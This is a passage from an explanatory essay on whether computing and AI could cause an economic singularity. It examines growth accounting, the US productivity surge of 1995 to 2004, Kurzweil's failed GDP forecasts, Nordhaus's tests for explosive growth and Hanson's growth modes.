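Growth accounts already include part of computing's contribution to other sectors, though a weight of 5% may seem far too small for an input that nearly all of them use. When an airline buys computers to plan its routes, growth accounting measures their contribution as the growth in the airline's computing power times computing's share of the airline's costs. Hulten's theorem uses total sales, including sales to other firms, so it also includes the gains that reach the airline's passengers, and adding those gains again would be double counting.

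Businesses are the main customers. Nordhaus calculated that they bought 77% of the information technology sold in the United States in 2002. If statisticians underestimate how much an airline's computers have improved, the airline appears to get more out of the same inputs, and the missing progress turns up as higher productivity in air travel. Total growth is unaffected. Progress can disappear from the total only when consumers buy the technology directly, and those purchases were about 2.5% of GDP. Even if the statistics missed ten percentage points of improvement in them every year, which Nordhaus considered an upper bound, total growth would be understated by only a quarter of a point. (He printed a tenth of that figure, apparently through a misplaced decimal point.)

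Spillovers in the strict sense are benefits that the buyer doesn't pay for, such as a new way of running a warehouse that other firms copy. They can be large. Baqaee and colleagues found that a Belgian manufacturer's unit costs fell by about 0.3% when it gained new suppliers amounting to 1% of its total. Under Hulten's assumptions, the effect would be zero. Baqaee and colleagues also estimated that turnover among suppliers could account for about half of Belgium's productivity growth between 2002 and 2018. A sector that keeps creating new kinds of suppliers, as computing has, may well contribute more than its sales imply.

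Spillovers enter the formula through the growth rate of the other sectors. Let g_c be the growth rate of computing, b the growth that other sectors would achieve anyway, and β the growth they gain from each point of growth in computing. Then

g = s · g_c + (1 − s)(b + β · g_c)

If β is constant and computing grows at a constant rate, the spillover adds the same amount to growth every year. In the example with 5% and 40%, the 2% growth of everything else already includes it. A new paradigm that keeps computing growing at its old rate therefore keeps the spillover the same size. The handover again prevents a slowdown but doesn't cause a speedup. Without it, growth might slow much more than computing's own share would suggest.

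If β rises, spillovers from computing speed up total growth. For total growth to reach 10% a year in the example, with computing still at 5% of output, each percentage point of growth in computing would have to add another 0.2 points to growth in the rest of the economy, or almost seven points in all. That might happen if computers quickly became useful for many more tasks. It would be even more likely if they could replace the slow inputs, especially human labour, because the elasticity would also rise.

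Growth would also accelerate if other sectors' growth depended on how much computing exists rather than on how fast it is growing. Suppose each doubling of computing permanently raised growth elsewhere by 0.1 percentage points. At 40% a year, computing doubles 29 times in sixty years, which would add 2.9 points. Growth in world product has not risen by nearly that much since the 1960s, so any such effect has been far weaker or has been offset by something else. If spillovers were growing, productivity growth should also have sped up in the industries that use computers. Nordhaus examined US productivity by industry from 1987 to 2014 and found no general acceleration outside the industries that make information technology, though his aim was to test whether official statistics were missing improvements in that technology.

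## Did the computing paradigms change economy-wide growth?

World product grew fastest in the decades after 1945, when computers were rare. Angus Maddison's figures put growth at 4.9% a year from 1950 to 1973, when Europe and Japan were rebuilding and catching up with American technology, and at 3.0% a year from 1973 to 1998. In 2025 it was 3.5%. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021) puts the average since 1900 at about 3%, lower than in De Long's series. These figures show no step up in growth when transistors replaced vacuum tubes or when integrated circuits replaced transistors.

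World totals could hide an effect in the countries that adopted computers first. The United States is the best place to look for such an effect, and the usual measure is labour productivity, or output per hour of work.

| Period | Fall in the cost of computing per year | US labour productivity growth per year | Part due to information technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 41% | 2.7% | no estimate |
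| 1974–1995 | 47% | 1.6% | 0.8 points |
| 1995–2004 | 61% | 3.1% | 1.5 points |
| 2004–2012 | 24% | 1.6% | 0.6 points |

The computing figures average the continuous rates that Nordhaus found up to 2004 and those of Coyle and Hampton after that. The first productivity figure comes from Chad Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*. The rest of the table uses growth accounting by David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*

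Computing improved slightly faster in the second period than in the first, while productivity growth fell by about 40%. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, a puzzle now called the Solow paradox. Computers' small share of capital explains much of it. Oliner and Sichel calculated in 1994 that computers made up only about 2% of American businesses' capital, so even very fast growth in computing power could add only a few tenths of a percentage point to total growth.

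### The surge of 1995 to 2004

Productivity growth then doubled. Growth accounts credit computing with the contribution of computers, software and communications equipment to the firms that use them, plus the efficiency gains of the industries that make them. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, attributed about two-thirds of the speed-up between the first and second halves of the 1990s to information technology. Over the longer periods in the table, computing accounts for about half of the speed-up, or 0.7 of the 1.5 points.

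Computing raised economy-wide growth in the United States for a time, through faster progress within the integrated-circuit paradigm and heavy investment. Dale Jorgenson, a pioneer of growth accounting, noted that chip makers moved from a three-year to a two-year product cycle around 1995, and that chip prices then fell faster.

The surge lasted about nine years. After 2004, productivity growth returned to its earlier rate, and the smaller contribution from information technology accounts for more than half of the drop. At the table's rates, output per hour doubles in 45 years before the surge, 23 years during it, and 45 years after it. Hanson's growth modes, by contrast, differ by factors of a hundred or more and last for centuries.

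Western Europe could buy the same computers, but its productivity growth slowed. Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer (2008) found in *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States* that output per hour in the fifteen countries then in the European Union grew by 2.4% a year from 1973 to 1995 and by 1.5% a year from 1995 to 2006.

Growth accounting leaves out spillovers, so computing may also have caused some of the other half of the American speed-up. But even if computing caused the whole speed-up, the effect was a temporary 1.5 percentage points a year.

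### Steam and electricity

Earlier general-purpose technologies were also slow to affect economy-wide growth. Nicholas Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated that steam contributed very little to British productivity growth before 1830. Its largest contribution, about 0.4 percentage points a year, came after 1850, nearly a century after James Watt's engine. Computing's 1.5 points were larger and came sooner.

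Optimists about computing prefer to compare it to electricity. Paul David pointed out in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half. Owners had built their factories around a single steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and they gained little by replacing it with one big electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building to suit the work. Manufacturing productivity then grew by about 5% a year in the 1920s.

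Growth in the economy as a whole changed much less. Nordhaus charts the growth of US total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital cannot explain, by decade since 1890. It rose from the late nineteenth century to a peak in the 1950s and has been far slower since 1970. Electricity, engines, chemicals and much else together raised the growth rate by perhaps two percentage points over half a century.

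David's argument gives a good reason to expect delays, and the surge of 1995 to 2004 may have been computing's equivalent of the 1920s surge from electrification. The biggest gains from AI may also come only after firms reorganise around it. But if AI follows the pattern of electricity, it will bring a decade or two of faster growth rather than a new growth mode.

Nordhaus thinks the pattern might not hold, because steam and electricity made workers more productive, whereas the singularity hypothesis concerns machines replacing human intelligence. An airline that cuts its cockpit crew from two pilots to one doubles its output per pilot, but cutting from one to none makes that ratio infinite.

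### Kurzweil's economic forecast

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil applied accelerating returns to the economy. He argued that the economy had grown exponentially throughout the twentieth century and that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially, though this acceleration had become noticeable only in the 1990s. He wrote that the Federal Reserve treated 3.5% a year as the fastest safe growth rate, but that the economy could safely grow faster. He expected recessions to become shallow and short, and the underlying growth rate to keep doubling about every decade.

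He gave no starting figure for that doubling. If 3.5% in 2001 is the start, the forecast runs as follows.

| Year | Growth rate if it doubles every decade | Actual US growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| 2011 | 7% | 1.6% |
| 2021 | 14% | about 6% |
| 2026 | 20% | about 2.2% (year to the third quarter) |

On this path the American economy would now be about nine times as large as in 2001, but it is about 1.7 times as large. The rest of the world did not make up the difference, since world product is growing by a little over 3% a year.

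FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a blog post from a Washington think tank, found that annual US growth exceeded 3.5% in only two years between 2002 and 2024. Those years were 2004, early in the housing bubble, and 2021, when the economy rebounded from the pandemic. The recession of 2008 and 2009, then the deepest since the 1930s, fell between them. According to FAI, later reprints of the essay omit the paragraph about 3.5%.

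Kurzweil had thin evidence for his claim that productivity was entering the steep part of its curve. He cited labour productivity growth of 1.6% a year up to 1994 and 2.4% after that, and a single quarter in 2000 when it grew at an annual rate of 5.3%. He was writing near the middle of the nine-year surge, and a few good years look much the same whether they are the start of an acceleration or a temporary gain.

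He also misdescribed the forecasts he was criticising. He called official projections for the US pension system linear because, by his account, they assumed a fixed growth rate of 3.5% a year for fifty years, but growth at a fixed percentage rate is exponential. He thought 3.5% was absurdly low, yet it has so far been too high, since US growth has averaged a little over 2% a year since 2001.

Recessions and a pandemic can push growth below its underlying rate for a year or two, but they don't explain why growth showed no upward trend over a quarter of a century.

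### The missing trillions

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil acknowledged that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s and called this a puzzle. His explanation, which FAI quotes at length, is that GDP leaves out most of the value of information products, many of which are free. The computer he used as a student cost $3.1 million in 1963, or about $30 million in 2023 dollars, and GDP included the full amount. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times as powerful but adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP. He suggested that the statistics miss several trillion dollars of the economy.

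The smartphone example is weaker evidence than it appears. Statisticians adjust price indexes for improvements in computers, so real GDP reflects far more progress than the phone's price suggests. Valuing a phone at what its computing power would have cost in 1963 also repeats the error of measuring output at old prices. FAI offers a simpler explanation for the low price, which is that people value each tenfold improvement in computing less than the one before.

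Kurzweil's other, better argument is that people spend time on free services when they could be earning money, so the services must be worth something to them. Using a method that Tim Worstall had used in Forbes, he valued the time that American adults on social media spent on Facebook in 2020, an average of 35 minutes a day, at the minimum wage of 7.25 dollars an hour. For about 186 million users, this comes to 287 billion dollars. He estimated more than a trillion dollars a year for all social media, while GDP included about 36 billion in advertising revenue.

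This method measures the time people give up, but their gain is only the amount by which they prefer Facebook to their next-best pastime. Someone who swaps an hour of television for an hour of scrolling adds 7.25 dollars to Kurzweil's total but may be only slightly happier. The same method would have assigned just as much value to an hour of television in earlier decades. If statisticians added the value of free entertainment to every year's output, GDP would be much higher, but its growth rate might hardly change.

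Even at face value, these sums are too small to make the 2001 forecast right. A trillion dollars was about 5% of US GDP in 2019. If all of that value had appeared since 2004, it would have added about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. Five trillion dollars by 2023 would have added about 0.9 points a year. For the forecast to be right, the economy would have to be more than five times its measured size.

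Syverson found evidence against a more modest claim, that the uncounted value of digital goods could explain the productivity slowdown after 2004. He calculated that if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace, the United States would have produced about $3 trillion more in 2015. Published estimates of what people gain from internet services fell far short of that. He also found the slowdown in dozens of countries, and its size was unrelated to how much information technology they made or used. If uncounted digital goods were the cause, the countries with the most digital goods should have had the largest apparent slowdowns.

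Mismeasurement also has to fit the timing, since it can explain a slowdown only if it got worse when the slowdown began. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil had already complained that official price statistics missed about one percentage point a year of quality improvement. Correcting a steady error of that size would raise growth by a point in every year, before and after 2004, and leave the slowdown the same size.

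In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf accepted that official figures understated progress in computer hardware. But the United States made more of its own hardware between 1995 and 2004 than afterwards, so the error lowered measured productivity growth more in the earlier period. Correcting it makes the slowdown in labour productivity slightly worse. They also argued that free services mostly make people's leisure more valuable, which is a real benefit but not a gain in business productivity.

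Kurzweil is right that GDP does not measure wellbeing, and people may be considerably better off than it suggests. Some of computing's benefits may even lower measured output. FAI cites research by Mark Aguiar and colleagues (2021), who concluded that better video games had led young American men to work fewer hours. But if computing's main benefits lie outside GDP, faster computing has not produced the double-exponential GDP growth that Kurzweil forecast.

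### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Steady past growth could still contain early signs of a break. Nordhaus looked for such signs in US data in a 2015 working paper. He defined a singularity as output growth of more than 20% a year, the same rate that Kurzweil's rule gives for 2026.

His model has two inputs, labour L and information capital K, and a technology level A that makes each unit of capital more productive:

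Y = F(AK, L)

As in the two-sector economy of computing and everything else, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, here between capital and labour. If it is above 1, capital's share of income rises towards 100%, and output becomes simply proportional to AK:

Y = cAK

where c is a constant. Capital differs from labour in that the economy can produce more of it. If people invest a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, the capital stock grows at

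g_K = scA − δ

As A grows exponentially, so does the first term on the right, and with it the growth rate of the whole economy. Nordhaus calls this unbounded growth. It is a double exponential, as described in the first section, and is finite at every date, like Kurzweil's curve. Kurzweil's conclusion follows from an ordinary economic model if machines can replace labour easily enough.

Even then, explosive growth may take a long time to arrive. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant labour force, an elasticity of 1.25 and technology that makes capital 10% more productive every year. Growth took about 70 years to become explosive, and it passed 20% a year around the time capital's share of income reached 80%. Wages rose too, by 200% a year in year 80, although labour's share was shrinking towards zero.

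The model implies several trends that should appear in the data beforehand. The table gives his results from the 2017 revision.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | US evidence | Nordhaus's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, too uncertain to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Far slower than in the mid-twentieth century | Negative |
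| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive, about a century away |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Ratio falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Rising, but computers themselves have lost share | Positive, over a century away |
| Hidden productivity gains in industries that use information technology | No general acceleration | Negative |

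In the version published in 2021, Nordhaus still tentatively concludes that the singularity is not near. A summary in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists two tests that the earlier table lacks. If the singularity were near, the prices of capital goods would be falling rapidly, but outside computing they are falling slowly. Wage growth would also be speeding up, but it has slowed.

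In the model, capital's share follows an S-curve, but extrapolating it in a straight line for a century makes little difference to the projected date. In 2015 the share was about 40%, so capital earned 67 cents for every dollar that labour earned. That ratio was growing by about 2% a year, and at that rate it would take some 90 years to reach the required four dollars. The date moves closer only if the ratio grows faster, either because capital improves faster or because it becomes a better replacement for labour.

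The main criticism came from a commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Nordhaus's paper, who objected that economic data from before a singularity could not contain even a hint of it. On this view, AI would start improving itself very rapidly once it crossed some threshold, and the economy would change only after that.

The objection holds if the break is sudden. Nordhaus's warning signs appear decades ahead because his simulation assumes a fixed elasticity and steady technical progress. If AI quickly became able to do work that only people can do now, the elasticity would jump, and earlier trends would be a poor guide. Even without a jump, the warning period may be short, as in the earlier example of a small, fast-growing part of the economy that hardly affected total growth in its first decade.

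The tests are therefore good evidence that no takeoff was under way in the 2010s, but much weaker evidence about what will happen once AI is far more capable. One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 somewhat below 50% on general economic arguments alone, with a meaningful chance of one soon. The commenter also thought that periods of slow growth tend to persist, so Roodman's model, with its median date of 2047, should add a delay of at least 20 to 40 years.

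Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates Nordhaus's exercise every month. It keeps three of his tests and adds nine. The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because a takeoff could move it in either direction. Firms may build up capital beforehand, which would raise the ratio, but once machines run most of production, each unit of capital should produce more, and the ratio should fall. Nordhaus's negative result on that test may therefore be weak evidence against an approaching takeoff.

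For each indicator, the lab estimates the range of values it would expect if any trend had stopped in 2010. A recent average in the top 5% of that range counts as strong evidence for a takeoff, and one in the next 15% counts as mild evidence. By mid-2026, two indicators gave strong evidence, three gave mild evidence and seven were neutral.

The strong signals are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both have long been rising, and a continued rise is enough for a high score because the comparison assumes that trends stopped in 2010. The mild signals are growth in electricity generation and the shares of information equipment and software, each measured within its own type of capital. Output, total factor productivity and labour productivity were all neutral, and the lab saw no decisive evidence of takeoff.

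Its most useful addition is the real interest rate, which partly answers the LessWrong objection. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders should demand higher interest before growth speeds up. Real rates were high in mid-2026 but within their normal range. Investors may be wrong, though, and rates would rise ahead of a takeoff only if investors expected it.

### Growth and productivity in 2026

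The American economy has since grown faster. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that it grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. An annual rate is how much the economy would grow in a year if it kept up the quarter's pace.

Quarterly growth rates vary widely. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows growth of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports 2.1% for early 2026. Including that figure, the four latest quarters average about 2.2%, close to the average since 2001. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, reports that forecasts based on incoming data pointed to 2.9% for the last quarter of the year.

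Labour productivity has followed a similar course. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), but by only 0.3% in manufacturing. Over the full year it rose 2.1% (BLS, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). The first estimate for the quarter came out before BEA raised its GDP growth figure from 3.4% to 4.3%, so a later estimate will probably be higher. The full-year rate of 2.1% is above the 1.6% of 2004 to 2012 but well below the 3.1% of the computer surge.

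AI contributed to the strong quarter. Brown attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment, which was lifted by AI data centre construction and software spending. Excluding inventories, demand from American consumers and businesses grew at a 5.8% rate.

Building an AI data centre adds to GDP at the time, whether or not its computers ever make anyone more productive. Imports reduce this effect. If a company spends a billion dollars on a data centre and 600 million of that goes on imported chips, GDP rises by 400 million. AI investment also raises growth only while it is increasing. If it rises from 1% to 2% of GDP in a year, with nothing spent on imports, it adds a percentage point to growth that year. If it then stays at 2%, it adds almost nothing the next year. A lasting speed-up has to come from using the computers, and would appear as several years of rising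 productivity growth.

FAI fitted a simple statistical model to quarterly US growth from the end of 2020 and calculated the range that should contain 99% of future quarters through 2027. Growth of 5% in a quarter is inside that range, so the 4.3% of 2026 is consistent with an ordinary good year. Growth of 10% would be far outside it. Around the start of 2026, Elon Musk forecast double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, so the data should show by the middle of 2027 whether he was right.

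## How do singularity arguments confuse the two ideas?

Kurzweil treated the pace of technology as the pace of the economy in his failed forecast of accelerating GDP. Other arguments for a singularity confuse technological paradigms with growth modes less openly, and some arguments against a singularity make the same mistake in reverse. Most of these arguments contain a useful point once the missing premise is added.

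### Milestones as a growth rate

Kurzweil's broadest evidence for acceleration is a chart of milestones in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil 2005). He plots major events since the origin of life by how long ago each happened and how long the next one took. The gaps shrink from two billion years between the first life and complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points fall close to a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil had already equated the "paradigm shift rate" with "the overall rate of technical progress" and said that it was doubling every decade.

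People's memories could produce such a line even if history did not accelerate. Suppose people remember about three important events for every factor of ten in age: three from 10,000 to 1,000 years ago, three from 1,000 to 100 years ago, and so on. Each event is then roughly half as old as the one before it. The gap between an event T years ago and the next one is therefore about T/2 years, which gives a straight line on Kurzweil's chart.

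The data fit this rule well. The physicist Theodore Modis collected fifteen lists of milestones, which Kurzweil used, and condensed them into 28 events. From the origin of life to the discovery of DNA's structure, each event is on average 2.1 times as old as the next. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis himself raised the possibility that the crowding of recent events is only a matter of perception. Someone had told him he should have included Facebook, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would even have heard of the internet. Sandberg makes the same complaint about all forecasts of this kind. One forecast he cites, that fundamental shifts in human thought would converge on the year 2053, was based on five data points.

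Kurzweil answers the charge of bias by saying that the line does not depend on his own choice of events. He combined the fifteen lists, from sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. Modis says that only twelve of them were independent. One had arrived without dates, which Modis filled in himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Even fifteen independent lists would not rule out this bias, because combining lists averages out only the errors on which they differ, and their authors were all looking back from about the same date. A better test would be to check whether the events in lists drawn up in 1800 or 1900 also cluster near the date of the list.

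If the line described a real process, it should continue. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the journalist Kevin Drum extended it from about 1975, where Kurzweil's chart stops, to the month before he was writing. The extended line implied that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

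In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) replied that it is invalid to extend a straight line into the future on a logarithmic time axis, and that the chart shows only that change accelerated in the past. He is right about the axis, since a scale of years before the present cannot include the future, but this also means the chart cannot support a forecast. The charge of bias concerns the past, and he still uses the chart as evidence that change accelerated then.

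On an ordinary time axis, the milestones do not double in frequency every decade either. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted Modis's dates with a hyperbola:

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

This gives about one milestone per thousand years around AD 29 and one per century around 1829. The rate doubles each time half the remaining time to 2029 passes, so the doubling time was a thousand years at the first date, a hundred at the second and about fourteen in 2000. Korotayev takes the near-perfect fit as evidence of a real regularity in evolution, though he expects a slowdown after 2029 rather than an explosion. But the memory rule also produces a hyperbola, with its singularity close to the date when people compiled the lists. On a chart covering billions of years, a 29-year gap between those dates is weak evidence against that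 explanation.

Modis tried to measure how much change each milestone brought. He assumed that all milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. By that definition, a milestone brings more change whenever its successor comes sooner, so the acceleration follows from the spacing alone. Even with these assumptions, two curves fitted the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The exponential predicted milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and one every six days by 2022. The S-curve predicted the next two for 2033 and 2078. Modis later reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the exponential's milestones had appeared. Someone who counts the smartphone or the AI chatbot as a milestone could disagree, and Modis's method cannot settle the dispute.

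A faster succession of paradigms can be a sign that a technology is nearing its limit. Modis calculates that when a large S-curve is made up of smaller ones, the small ones last longest in the middle of the large curve and become shorter as it nears its ceiling. In his example, a labourer who loads computers onto trucks notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to, and infers that the technology is about 87% exhausted.

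The counting argument fails because it doesn't measure how large each advance was. In the earlier formula for a chain of paradigms, g = ln M / τ, a list of milestones gives the interval τ but not the gain M. Anyone who measures M for some service, as Nordhaus did for computing, can calculate its growth rate directly, without the milestones. A count also reveals little about the whole economy. Modis lists eleven milestones in the last 36,000 years, and only two of them, farming and the Industrial Revolution, match a change in Hanson's growth modes.

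### From one sector to the whole economy

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil writes that acceleration applies to everything from electronics and biology to "the size of the economy". But his 2045 date for the singularity comes mostly from computing. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he reached it by extrapolating hardware trends and guessing how much machine computation would greatly disrupt society.

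The calculation assumes that a thousand dollars will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. The world already spends more than 100 billion dollars a year on computation, which at that price would buy 10²⁵ calculations per second. Kurzweil puts a human brain at 10¹⁶, so one year's spending would match the raw computing power of a billion brains. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecast that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

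These are estimates of capacity, and buyers could value a billion brains' worth of calculation very highly or very little. Estimating world product from capacity also requires knowing computing's share of output and how easily computing replaces other inputs. Adding premises about these can repair the argument, but its conclusion then depends mostly on those premises.

Kurzweil's own equations leave out the link between computing and the economy. They assume that spending on computation grows at a fixed rate, however useful computers become. Sandberg asks why it should. If better computers enrich the economy that pays for them, spending N should rise with knowledge W. Putting N = kW, where k is a constant, into Kurzweil's model gives

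dW/dt = C₁C₂k · W²

and knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. Weaker feedback only postpones the date, unless diminishing returns offset it. So the model produces Kurzweil's double exponential only if computing does not speed up the economy that funds it. With that feedback, it produces the infinite knowledge that he had dismissed as implausible.

### Brains, computers and economies on one scale

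Kurzweil also compares the pace of biological and technological evolution. The most advanced mammals, he writes, gained about one cubic inch of brain every hundred thousand years, whereas computers double their capacity roughly every year. The first rate is a fixed amount and the second is a proportion. For a human brain of about 80 cubic inches, the first is equivalent to doubling about every 5.5 million years. Computing is still vastly faster, but brain volume and calculations per second are different quantities, and Kurzweil acknowledges that neither alone determines intelligence.

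Doubling times for different quantities can be compared, because each is a length of time. But the comparison depends on which quantities one chooses to measure. If an animal's abilities rose with the square of its brain size, they would double in half the time its brain size took to double.

Hanson faces this problem when he places the growth of animal brains before the hunting mode. He combined two trends: the body mass of the largest animal doubled every 70 million years, and the ratio of brain volume to the two-thirds power of body volume doubled every 50 million. Adding two-thirds of the first growth rate to the second gives a doubling time of 34 million years for the largest brain. Human growth under hunting was about 150 times faster than this combined trend, 220 times faster than the trend in relative brain size, and 310 times faster than the trend in body mass.

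In his paper's introduction, Hanson counts brain growth as one of four distinct growth modes so far. He acknowledges that brain size isn't directly comparable with world product, but he included it because an economy of human-like creatures had to wait for a human-sized brain to evolve. That is a good reason to put brain size in a history of growth but a weaker reason to use it as a data point, and his caveat doesn't affect the forecasts.

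Hanson's range for the next mode's doubling time, 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, stays the same if brain growth is left out, though it then rests on two cases. Brain growth matters more for the date. Hanson got three dates by assuming that every mode multiplies world product by a similar factor, and only the one based on the brain, 2072, is still in the future. He also counted how often each mode's own contribution doubled while it was the largest. That method gives 2067 and 2075 from the economic modes and 2120 from the brain, so the first two are the better figures for anyone who wants a date without mixing units.

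### Moore's law as evidence for a new growth mode

Growth modes and Moore's law can look like two independent reasons to expect much faster growth. Hanson combines them when he admits it is hard to see how an economy could double in weeks, then calls it "at least suggestive" that computer hardware has doubled every one to two years for decades.

People have kept improving computer hardware quickly for a long time in an economy that grows far more slowly, so the objection that nothing people make could improve so quickly is wrong. But hardware's doubling time is 23 to 80 times longer than the doubling time Hanson forecasts for the economy. The figures he cites from Moravec and Kurzweil also measure price-performance, while his forecast would require the economy to double the value of what it produces.

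Hanson's idea that a new growth mode starts small gives a more specific reason to care about fast-growing parts of the economy. The number of scientific journals, his possible forerunner of industry, had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. Computer hardware could be a similar forerunner. But Hanson chose journals in hindsight, from several possible measures. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every ten, while his two models put industry's doubling time at 15 and 6.3 years. With several measures and two models to choose from, a rough match is likely, and Hanson claimed only weak support from it.

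How much fast hardware progress should raise the odds of a new growth mode depends on how likely that progress would be without one. Suppose someone gives a new mode a 10% chance, and thinks hardware would improve this fast with 90% probability if a new mode were coming and 60% if not. Seeing the fast progress should then raise their estimate from 10% to 14%. By Hanson's own account, processes that outgrow the economy for a while are common, so the probability of fast hardware progress without a new mode cannot be very low.

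The two lines of evidence also depend on each other. To explain how the next growth mode might come about, Hanson cites forecasts that computers will match the human brain and replace most labour. His argument relies on hardware to bring about the new mode, so the forecast of that mode would be weaker if hardware failed to do so.

The two theories also disagree about present growth. Kurzweil expects growth to speed up continuously, while Hanson's model has roughly constant growth between transitions. Sandberg notes that this contradicts the claim that growth has been accelerating recently. A few decades of steady growth in world product therefore support Hanson's account over Kurzweil's.

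### Steady GDP as evidence that nothing is happening

Critics of the singularity can make the opposite mistake. Modis fitted an S-curve to US GDP and found that it matched the data better than an exponential. He concluded that GDP would "certainly not contribute" to a singularity around 2045, because its growth would slow progressively from 2013. If growth was about 2% a year at the curve's midpoint in 2013, the logistic formula gives 1.5% for 2026. Actual growth was about 2.2% over the latest four quarters. His forecast has the same weakness as Kurzweil's, because both men extended a fitted curve far beyond the data and assumed that nothing would interrupt it.

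Steady GDP growth is even weaker evidence about progress within AI. If a sector with 1% of output doubled its growth rate from 30% to 60% a year, total growth would rise by only 0.3 percentage points, a change that is easy to miss when quarterly growth figures swing by several points. A jump in AI capabilities might not raise the sector's sales at first. Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell about seven times as fast after February 2026 as before, yet US growth over the four quarters to September 2026 was close to its average since 2001.

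Steady GDP growth also doesn't rule out a sudden break. Hanson worked through a hypothetical new growth mode in which the economy doubles every 2.3 weeks, assuming it would blend with the old economy as gradually as industry had blended with farming. In 2040, growth is less than 0.4% above its previous rate, or about a hundredth of a percentage point for an economy that had been growing at 3%, so statistics up to then would give no warning. In 2041, the first year with a noticeable effect, growth is 6% above its previous rate, or about 3.2% instead of 3%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

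A break can also occur without acceleration within AI. Sandberg describes a model by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence improves at a steady rate from a very low starting point. People barely notice until the machines cross the narrow range of human ability, and then the improvement seems sudden. Kurzweil made a related point in his reply to Kelly. When the early internet grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000, it interested only a few thousand scientists, but the same three doublings from 10 million transformed the world.

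Steady growth is still good evidence against a gradual acceleration that should already have begun, such as the one Kurzweil forecast in 2001, but weak evidence against a change that would depend on machines crossing a threshold they have not reached.

### Arguments that keep the ideas apart

In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people mash several different theories into "Singularity paste". He separated the theories and gave each a modest core claim and a stronger claim.

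| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future very strange | Nobody can predict anything beyond that point |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter ones | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, until physical limits intervene |

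The three schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. For example, someone who predicts the year 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI assumes that such AI would neither make the future unpredictable nor speed up progress in chips. Kurzweil belongs to the first school. Hanson's growth modes fit none of the three, since none of the schools concerns world product.

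Sandberg distinguishes nine meanings of "singularity". He puts Kurzweil's law under accelerating change and self-improving technology. He puts Hanson's growth modes under accelerating change, phase transitions (shifts to a new form of organisation) and inflexion points (where growth stops speeding up). Both ideas therefore fall under accelerating change, which Sandberg defines as rapid technological growth with "linked economical growth and social change". This definition assumes the link between technology and the economy that an argument would have to justify.

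The argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on paradigms or growth modes. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would start a chain of improvements. The chain keeps growing only if each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement. If the average is 0.9, a chain that starts with one improvement ends after about ten in total. If it is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred. A chart of past milestones cannot show this average, and Sandberg says that such data can neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion.

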